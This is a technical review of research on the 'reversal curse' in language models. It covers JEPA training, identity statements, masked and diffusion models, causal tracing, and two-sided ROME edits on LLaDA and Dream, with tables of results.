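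Wang and Sun then changed what the model has to predict. They used a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a representation of the missing part of its input instead of the missing part itself. For the fact about Cruise's mother, the model would predict a vector for Pfeiffer, and training would move that prediction closer to the vector the model forms when it reads "Mary Lee Pfeiffer". The output is therefore in the same space as the input, even though her name has several tokens.

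This restored much of the ability to reverse facts, without masked training or reversed copies of the training text. It is good evidence for the inconsistency hypothesis, because the names still had two tokens and the main change was that the model now predicted entities in the same form as it read them. But performance was worse when more entities shared parts of their names and when the network was deeper, which Wang and Sun attribute to entanglement.

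### How one entity's update reaches another

Suppose an MLP computes an entity's state from its name:

$$f(x) = W_2\, h(x), \qquad h(x) = \sigma(W_1 x)$$

Here $x$ represents the name, $h(x)$ contains the activations of the hidden neurons, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. A training step on entity $a$ changes the output matrix by

$$\Delta W_2 = -\eta\, g\, h(a)^{\top}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $a$'s state. The same change alters the state of another entity $b$ by

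$$\Delta f(b) = \Delta W_2\, h(b) = -\eta\,\big(h(a) \cdot h(b)\big)\, g$$

So the update leaks from $a$ to $b$ in proportion to the overlap of their hidden activations. If $h(a) = (1,1,0)$ and $h(b) = (1,0,1)$, the overlap is 1, while the overlap of $h(a)$ with itself is 2. Entity $b$ then receives half of the change meant for $a$. (Updates to $W_1$ add further terms, which this calculation leaves out.)

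This calculation has the same form as the one for stored facts, but overlap between keys now moves the entity's own representation instead of putting the wrong fact into the answer. This is a particular problem for reversal, which depends on each entity's vector being in the right place relative to its partner's. If training on Michael Jordan shifts the vector for Michael Duncan, it can spoil a relation the model had already learned for Duncan.

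This also helps explain why single embeddings worked so well. Looking up a row in an embedding table is the same as using an $h$ with a single 1, in a different position for each entity. Any two entities have zero overlap, so the lookup doesn't leak. Models with one embedding per entity therefore started without either of Wang and Sun's two problems. With two-token names, the layers must compute each entity's vector using shared weights, and each added layer is another place where updates can leak.

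To reduce the leaks, Wang and Sun added a memory layer, which has many slots but uses only a few for each input. Two entities that use different slots therefore hardly affect each other. The memory layer improved the JEPA model further, but only once the model had joined the two roles. Protecting Pfeiffer's input state from interference is of little use if the forward fact never changed that state, so the inconsistency seems to be the more basic problem.

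### Teaching a model that Bob is Bob

Another approach leaves the architecture alone and adds identity statements, like the earlier "The name of Alice is Alice", to the training data. *Identity Bridge* (Lin, Chen and Xu, 2025) introduced these to address a different failure. A model may learn who wrote a novel and where that author was born, but still be unable to say where the novel's author was born without writing out the intermediate step. It has learned "A leads to B" and "B leads to C", where A is the novel, B the author and C the city, but can't combine them. Adding "B leads to B" to the training data enabled the model to do so.

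Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026) argue in *Feature Resemblance*, much as Wang and Sun hypothesize, that the model can't automatically equate the B it outputs with the B it reads. They trained small models on artificial facts with and without the identity statements, and measured how similar the models' internal representations of A and B became. A similarity of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

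| Model | Identity statements | Similarity of A and B | Combined questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | No | 0.006 | 1.7% |
| One layer | Yes | 0.913 | 100% |
| GPT-2 | No | 0.016 | 0% |
| GPT-2 | Yes | 0.964 | 99.7% |

A and B are different entities, but the model represents them similarly because "A leads to B" and "B leads to B" have the same answer, and training gives similar representations to inputs that share an answer. What the model learns about B, such as that it leads to C, then carries over to A. None of these questions tested facts in reverse, so the results support the mechanism but don't show that it overcomes the reversal curse.

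Ma and colleagues applied the idea to reversal. For each couple, their most successful training data contained three kinds of statement, here without the question-and-answer format:

- The name of Alice's husband is Bob.
- The name of Bob is Bob.
- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.

The first two statements have the same answer, so training should make the model's representations of "Alice's husband" and "Bob" more similar. The third gives the wife of "Alice's husband", and the model should then apply that fact to Bob. The test question is "The wife of Bob is?" No statement requires the model to produce Alice's name from Bob's, and the model could complete the third by copying "Alice" from earlier in the sentence.

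In their theoretical model, the opposite vectors for "husband" and "wife" cancel, so the third statement is equivalent to the plain "The name of Alice is Alice". These vectors don't necessarily cancel in a pretrained model, which may be why the plain version failed in practice.

A one-layer transformer trained on ten pairs learned to reverse all of them. The pretrained Llama model reversed about half of the facts about invented couples and did about as well on a second task with parents and children. Accuracy also depended on weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights throughout training. On the couples, it averaged 12% with a weight decay of 0.15, 55% with 0.30 and 33% with 0.45.

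The identity statements also led the model to repeat the name in the question. Early in training, it answered "The wife of Bob is?" with "Bob" almost every time, presumably because repeating a name is an easy way to complete the identity statements. The rate of such answers dropped to about 10% within the first 200 steps and then slowly rose again, reaching around 60% with the plain version. Ma and colleagues cite this shortcut as one reason accuracy stayed so far below 100%.

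The order of training may also matter. Xu, Yan and Zhang tested a related task in which a model learns that chairs and sofas are both used for resting and that sofas are furniture, and then has to infer that chairs are furniture. On an artificial version of this task, GPT-2 succeeded every time if it learned the shared property of both entities before the extra fact about one of them, or together with it. When it learned last that the entity with the extra fact had the shared property, it succeeded 0.7% of the time. The pretrained models they tested showed a smaller difference in the same direction. If reversal works in the same way, adding identity statements to a finished model may do little for the facts it has already learned.

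There is less evidence that the method helps with real facts. When Lin, Chen and Xu finetuned pretrained models on real two-step questions, the identity statements brought no significant improvement. They think pretraining already provides something like an identity bridge, since these models can restate text. That may be true for two-step questions, but what pretraining provides isn't enough for reversal, where the same models fail. Ma and colleagues offer another explanation, that earlier work used the plain wording.

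### Success and failure without a special design

Some models learn to reverse facts about people with several-token names without JEPA or identity statements. The invented families of Kim and colleagues had names like "Emily Scott Wall", and the best models still named more than 98% of the missing parents correctly. This depended heavily on weight decay. Kim and colleagues trained 27 models, with nine values from 0 to 6 and three runs for each. Every run with a value below 1 failed. At higher values, some runs succeeded and others failed, and the outcome could differ between runs with identical settings. (A common value for training large language models is 0.1.)

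So a two-token name doesn't make failure inevitable. But the task was easier than it would be with real text, because the model could copy the family's shared middle and last names and only had to choose a first name. It could also combine facts, for instance by finding a child's mother and then her husband. The matrices that Kim and colleagues fitted to the successful model support this, since multiplying the ones for "husband" and "mother" gave a good matrix for "father".

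Weight decay helped in experiments by Kim and colleagues, Ma and colleagues, and Lin, Chen and Xu. Strong weight decay penalises large weights, so a shared structure probably incurs a smaller penalty than many separate entries. If a model can fit its training data with a table of one-way facts, training does not push it towards a better structure unless something penalises the table.

Training a model on some facts in both directions isn't enough by itself to make it reverse others. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained an ordinary next-word model from scratch on facts about 1,000 entities and 20 relations. Of the 40,000 statements in both directions, they held back only 200, each the reverse of a statement that remained in training. The model got almost none of the 200 right. This is hard to reconcile with Wang and Sun's success with single embeddings. The setups differ in several ways, including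 the random tokens Coda-Forno and colleagues put around each fact, so it isn't clear which difference matters.

### What this does to the lookup-table argument

Nanda argued that training on "A is B" strengthens only the lookup from A to B. Wang and Sun's results don't show a stored entry being read backwards. In the example with rotations, the reverse query still uses its own matrix, which the model learned from other families. But training on a forward fact can still help with its reverse. If both lookups use the same vector for Pfeiffer, training the first also changes the input to the second.

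So the architecture alone doesn't force transformers to fail at reverse retrieval. They fail when learning the forward fact changes only things that the reverse query doesn't use, which seems to be normal for a model that reads and writes names token by token. This would also leave the object state without a pointer to the subject.

These successes depended on extra preparation, though. For the single embeddings, the researchers decided in advance what counted as an entity. Ordinary text doesn't label its entities, and it may refer to the same man as "Tom Cruise", "Cruise" or "the star of *Top Gun*". A JEPA model predicts a vector for a person, so it would need another component to write the name. Ma and colleagues had to add specially worded statements about each couple, and their model still failed on about half of the reverse queries.

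It is also uncertain how well the diagnosis applies to large pretrained models. The best evidence for it comes from experiments that change how models represent artificial entities and test whether reversal improves. A more direct test would compare a pretrained model's state after processing a person's name with its state just before producing that name, both for facts it can reverse and for facts it can't. If Wang and Sun are right, a simple map fitted on some people should match the two states for new people much better when the model can reverse the fact. The comparison would have to control for fame, because the training data is more likely to contain well-known people in both roles and their facts in both orders.

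## Models trained to predict in both directions

Some language models learn to predict earlier words from later ones and later words from earlier ones, and these models often answer reverse queries correctly. Such a model might store the fact that Pfeiffer is Cruise's mother once, in a form that works from either name, or it might store a separate entry for each direction. As with autoregressive models, researchers can test which by teaching or editing a fact in one direction only and then querying it in the other.

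In probability theory the two directions are linked. For two names that occur together in a sentence,

$$P(\text{Cruise}, \text{Pfeiffer}) = P(\text{Cruise})\,P(\text{Pfeiffer} \mid \text{Cruise}) = P(\text{Pfeiffer})\,P(\text{Cruise} \mid \text{Pfeiffer})$$

A perfect model of how names occur together would therefore give the right probability in both directions. If Cruise always comes first in the text, a left-to-right model is trained only on the factors in the middle expression. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) describes the reversal curse as a failure to learn the same joint distribution when it is factored in a different order.

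### Training on hidden words

Masked language modelling hides some words in a text and trains a model to fill them in. The best-known example is BERT, which Google released in 2018 and trained with about 15% of the tokens hidden. BERT has no causal mask, so every position can use information from the whole text. Given "(blank)'s mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", it has to produce "Tom Cruise".

Masked finetuning gets a similar effect from a model that keeps its causal mask. In *Closing the Data-Efficiency Gap Between Autoregressive and Masked Diffusion LLMs*, Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025) put a copy of each text, with parts blanked out, before the intact text and trained the model to reconstruct the intact version. For example, "(blank)'s mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" might come before "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", so the model reads Pfeiffer's name before it has to produce "Tom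 Cruise". Models trained this way resisted the reversal curse. They could also answer questions about new facts without seeing each fact in several wordings, which ordinary finetuning required.

A masked diffusion model fills in hidden words too, but it practises with anything from a few gaps to an almost blank page, so that it can write text from scratch. For each training text, a fraction $t$ between 0 and 1 is drawn at random, and each token disappears with probability $t$. The model then minimises

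$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\ \text{hidden}} \log p(x^i \mid x_t)\right]$$

where $x_t$ is the text with gaps and $x^i$ is the original token at position $i$. To write an answer, the model starts from a row of gaps and predicts all of them. It keeps the predictions it is most confident about, hides the rest again and repeats. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained a model of this kind called LLaDA, with 8 billion weights, and report that it beat GPT-4o at completing poems in reverse. Another masked diffusion model, Dream, started from the weights of Qwen2.5, an autoregressive model.

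*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* compared two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, with three autoregressive models. The researchers finetuned all five on facts about celebrities and their parents, stated in one order, then gave the second name and asked for the first. LLaDA and Dream were right 44% to 54% of the time, and the autoregressive models 0.5% to 16%. According to the paper's theory, hiding the name that comes first during training strengthens an association from object to subject, which the model can reuse when the reverse query changes the word order. Left-to-right training does not strengthen that association.

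### What the model has to practise

Coda-Forno and colleagues tested which part of masked training produces this success. Most of their training facts appeared in both orders, so that the models could learn which relations are inverses of each other. The test facts appeared in training only with the subject first. They call the subject the "source" and the object the "target", regardless of which comes first in the query. The table gives the share of reverse queries the models answered correctly.

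| Facts | Masked language modelling | Masked finetuning | Either method, with the subject never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial three-token facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Models given ordinary next-word training scored close to zero on all of these. The first row comes from small models trained from scratch. The other two compare BERT-Large, which has 340 million weights, with the 4-billion-weight version of Gemma 3, so the difference in scores may partly reflect the models rather than the training methods.

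In the last column, the researchers still hid relation words and objects but always left the subject's name visible, and reversal failed completely. BERT could still read the sentence in both directions at every training step, so two-way attention isn't enough. Practice at writing the subject's name isn't enough either, because in masked finetuning the model still had to write the name as part of the intact sentence, but could copy it from the version with gaps. Reversal worked only when training made the model produce the subject from the object without the subject's name there to copy.

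These models are trained to predict the subject from the object within sentences written in the forward order. This ability carries over to sentences that start with the object and use the inverse relation. The models therefore don't work out the reverse direction from the forward one.

On the artificial facts, masked language modelling succeeded reliably only when training hid both the subject and the object, whereas masked finetuning gave some correct answers whenever it sometimes hid the subject. It isn't clear why hiding the object mattered for masked language modelling, since the answer to a reverse query is never the object.

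Another experiment produced something like a reversal curse in the opposite direction. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained a masked language model on forward sentences and hid the subject or the relation, but never the object. The model then had to fill in the object, in the same sentence and in the same order as in training. It scored 0%, even though the object had been in plain view at every step. That is hard to explain if the model had stored one two-way fact. (There is a duller possibility. If training never asked for those objects at all, the model may simply have learned not to produce their names.)

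The models that succeeded had learned the role of each name in a relation, not just that the two names belong together. One training sentence was "femp are more dangerous than glon". When the researchers swapped the roles and asked what glon are more dangerous than, the models never answered "femp".

### Distances and difference vectors

Coda-Forno and colleagues also looked for a link between the two directions inside the models. They recorded the activations of the MLP neurons (the MLP's key, in Meng and colleagues' sense) at the position where the model predicts the missing entity, once for the forward query and once for the reverse query. For 20 facts, they measured the cosine distance between the two sets of activations, which is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are perpendicular.

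The forward and reverse activations were far apart with both training methods. In the masked language model, the activations for a fact's reverse looked much like those for an unrelated fact. As a baseline, the distance between one fact's activations with the answer hidden and with it visible was also measured, to show how small the distance can be when the fact is the same.

The distances are weak evidence that the model stores the two directions of a fact separately. They are consistent with separate storage because two keys with little overlap can't trigger the same entry in an MLP. But the two queries name different entities and require different answers, so we'd expect different activations at that position however the model stores the fact. The measurement also leaves out anything the model looks up at the position of the entity's name.

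Distant states could still have a regular relationship. Perhaps reversing a fact always moves the state by roughly the same vector, in which case the model could reuse that step for any fact. To look for one, the researchers subtracted the reverse state from the forward state,

$$\Delta_{\text{rev}} = h_{\text{forward}} - h_{\text{reverse}}$$

and also subtracted the states of other facts from the same forward state. They then trained a linear classifier to tell the true reversals from the other differences.

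With masked finetuning, the classifier did no better than guessing when the other fact was unrelated or shared only the relation. With masked language modelling, it failed mainly when the other fact had the same subject. Coda-Forno and colleagues take this as further evidence that both methods store a second entry instead of learning a general operation for reversing facts. However, masked finetuning groups facts by subject more strongly when judged by the distances, while masked language modelling does so when judged by the classifier.

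The probe tests only linear links, as the researchers point out, so it could miss a regular but nonlinear link. It could also miss some linear links. Suppose reversing a fact turns its vector by 90 degrees, as in the earlier example with rotations. Turning $(1,0)$ gives $(0,1)$, and the difference is $(1,-1)$. Turning $(-1,0)$ gives $(0,-1)$, and the difference is $(-1,1)$, which points the opposite way. A single matrix reverses every fact here, but the differences have no common direction for the classifier to find. The training experiments are better evidence for two entries than either of these measurements.

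### A lookup that starts at the object

Researchers can trace a successful reverse lookup in masked diffusion models. On forward queries, these models resemble autoregressive ones. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, repeated Meng and colleagues' causal tracing on LLaDA and Dream and found the same early site, in the early-to-middle MLPs at the last subject token. The site's effect was weaker and more spread out than in comparable autoregressive models, even when both kinds of model assigned similar probabilities to the facts. Edits also worked best at the last subject token.

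*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* traced facts by putting gaps in the prompt instead of adding noise, since these models are already trained on text with gaps. The clean prompt shows the subject and hides the object, while the corrupted prompt hides both. The researchers restored parts of the clean run at the subject's tokens and measured what fraction of the lost probability this recovered. These are the results for LLaDA, whose layers are numbered from 0.

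| Restored at the subject's tokens | Share of the lost probability recovered |
|---|---|
| Attention in layer 0 | 0.24 |
| MLPs in layers 1 to 8 | 0.78 |
| Both of these | 0.94 |
| Everything in layers 0 to 8 | 0.94 |

No other single layer's attention or MLP had much effect. To test what attention contributes in layer 0, the researchers restricted what the subject's tokens could read there. 84% of that layer's attention effect remained when these tokens could read only the relation words, and 21% remained when they could read only one another. These estimates are noisy (the standard error on the 84% is about 18 points), but an experiment on Dream supports them. The researchers took the state at an entity's name after the first layer and used it to search for a matching statement about that entity. The match had the right relation, out of four, 54% of the time. When they subtracted what attention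 had brought in from the relation words, this fell to 27%, close to chance, although the state still identified the entity every time.

An autoregressive model loads attributes at "Cruise" before it processes "mother", whereas a masked diffusion model can bring "mother" into the state at "Cruise" in the first layer. Its early MLPs can then look up the person and the relation together. The lookup key therefore depends on how the question words the relation and on which of the two entities is visible.

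The researchers then traced 156 prompts that showed LLaDA the object and hid the subject. The object's position now had the large effects. Restoring its state in the early layers recovered more than 90% of the lost probability, and restoring its MLP contributions in layers 0 to 8 recovered up to about 90%. Attention at the object's position again had its largest effect in layer 0, at about 45%. The hidden subject's position became important only in the last layers, where the model produces the answer.

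Any effect has to begin at the object's position, because only the object differs between the clean and corrupted prompts. The MLP result is more informative. It suggests that the model retrieves information about the subject at the object's position, instead of first carrying the object's name to the gap and looking it up there. The forward lookup works the same way, starting from the subject.

The 90% figure has several limitations. It is a share of the probability lost, so it doesn't show how likely the right name was originally. Several subjects in this benchmark often share an object, in which case the object can't identify just one of them. LLaDA's training also hides words at either end of a sentence, so the model was trained on these facts in both directions. The trace shows where a reverse lookup happens in a model that has one, but testing whether it uses the same entry as the forward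 lookup would require editing the model.

### Editing one side and then both

*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* applied ROME to LLaDA and Dream, using edits from BAKE, the benchmark on which weight editors for autoregressive models almost never changed the reverse answer. To insert the false fact that Paris is the capital of England, a forward edit hides "England" and finds a value that makes the model fill it in. ROME then writes this value under the key at "Paris".

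To edit the other side too, the researchers put "England" in the sentence, hid "Paris" and found a value that makes the model fill in "Paris". They wrote this second value in the same MLP, under the key at "England". A fuller version also uses copies of the sentence with 40% or 70% of the relation words hidden, so that the edit depends less on the exact wording. A reverse answer counts as correct if the model assigns a higher probability to the new subject than to the old one.

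| What the researchers edited | LLaDA, forward | LLaDA, reverse | Dream, forward | Dream, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 22.4% | – | 20.3% |
| Subject side only | 95.5% | 22.5% | 94.9% | 20.1% |
| Both sides | 97.0% | 42.0% | 94.1% | 73.0% |
| Both sides, with some relation words hidden | 98.5% | 63.2% | 97.7% | 83.6% |

Before any edit, the models preferred the new subject about a fifth of the time. Editing the subject side barely changed this, by +0.17 percentage points in LLaDA and −0.13 in Dream. In Dream, the edits carried over to 88% of rephrased forward prompts, so they weren't tied to one wording. Finetuning on the new facts slightly lowered the reverse scores of both models.

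The forward edit didn't affect LLaDA's lookup from the object, so this failure can't be blamed on the lack of such a lookup, as it could be in autoregressive models. Adding the object-side key raised the reverse scores to 42% and 73%, and hiding relation words raised them further, to 63.2% and 83.6%. The extra training examples don't explain the second improvement, because LLaDA scored 63.8% when the researchers removed other examples to keep the total the same.

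Yes-or-no questions gave different results, as they had with autoregressive models. A forward edit alone raised the score by 8 points in LLaDA and 14 in Dream, presumably through a forward lookup again. Before any editing, LLaDA already favoured "yes" for 31% of the questions and Dream for 18%. BAKE's published results are calculated as if this starting score were zero, so some of the answers attributed to editing methods may be ones the models would have given anyway.

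### Trigger strength

When ROME writes a value under one key, any other key receives only a fraction of the change, which helps to explain why the forward edit does not also change recall in the reverse direction. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* calls this fraction the trigger strength and measures it for 1,000 BAKE edits in LLaDA, using the highest value across the positions in each prompt.

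With a forward key alone, rephrased forward prompts had an average trigger strength of 0.61, while reverse queries had 0.08. Adding a reverse key raised the figure for reverse queries to 0.56, and hiding relation words raised it to 0.61. In a separate test, prompts about other subjects stayed at about 0.03, so the additional keys didn't make the edits affect unrelated facts.

The value under the key at "Paris" promotes "England", the name already in the question, so a trigger strength of 0.08 isn't a weak reverse link. Because the reverse query needs a different key and a different value, the second edit has to supply both.

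Trigger strength doesn't fully explain LLaDA's accuracy. Hiding relation words raised trigger strength on reverse queries only from 0.56 to 0.61, but accuracy rose by 21 points. Much of that gain probably came from a better value. On rephrased forward prompts, trigger strength hardly changed, yet the edit's effect on the answer more than doubled.

### One fact or two entries

The success of the two-sided edits doesn't prove that LLaDA originally stored its facts in two entries. The researchers chose the second value because it made the model name the subject, so we'd expect it to work either way. The failure of the forward edit is stronger evidence, although, as with autoregressive models, the edit could have left a shared entry elsewhere in the network unchanged.

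The training and editing experiments are both explained more simply if the models store a fact as two entries, one for each direction. Coda-Forno and colleagues' models failed on reverse queries when they were never trained to predict the subject from the object. LLaDA and Dream failed on reverse queries about edited facts when the edit stored nothing under the object's key. If these models stored each fact as a single entry that worked in both directions, learning the forward direction should have produced at least some correct reverse answers in both cases.

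Networks don't have to work this way, since editing a fact also changed the reverse fact in some of Kim and colleagues' small models. But experiments on larger models have found little sign of this effect, even when the models answer reverse queries well.

A model can therefore look up a fact from its object, using a separate entry stored under the object. It doesn't need to have been trained in both directions from the start. Dream was initialized with weights from a left-to-right model and then trained further with some words hidden, and object-side edits worked even better in it than in LLaDA. So when an autoregressive model can't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, it is probably because no entry for him was stored under her name during training.
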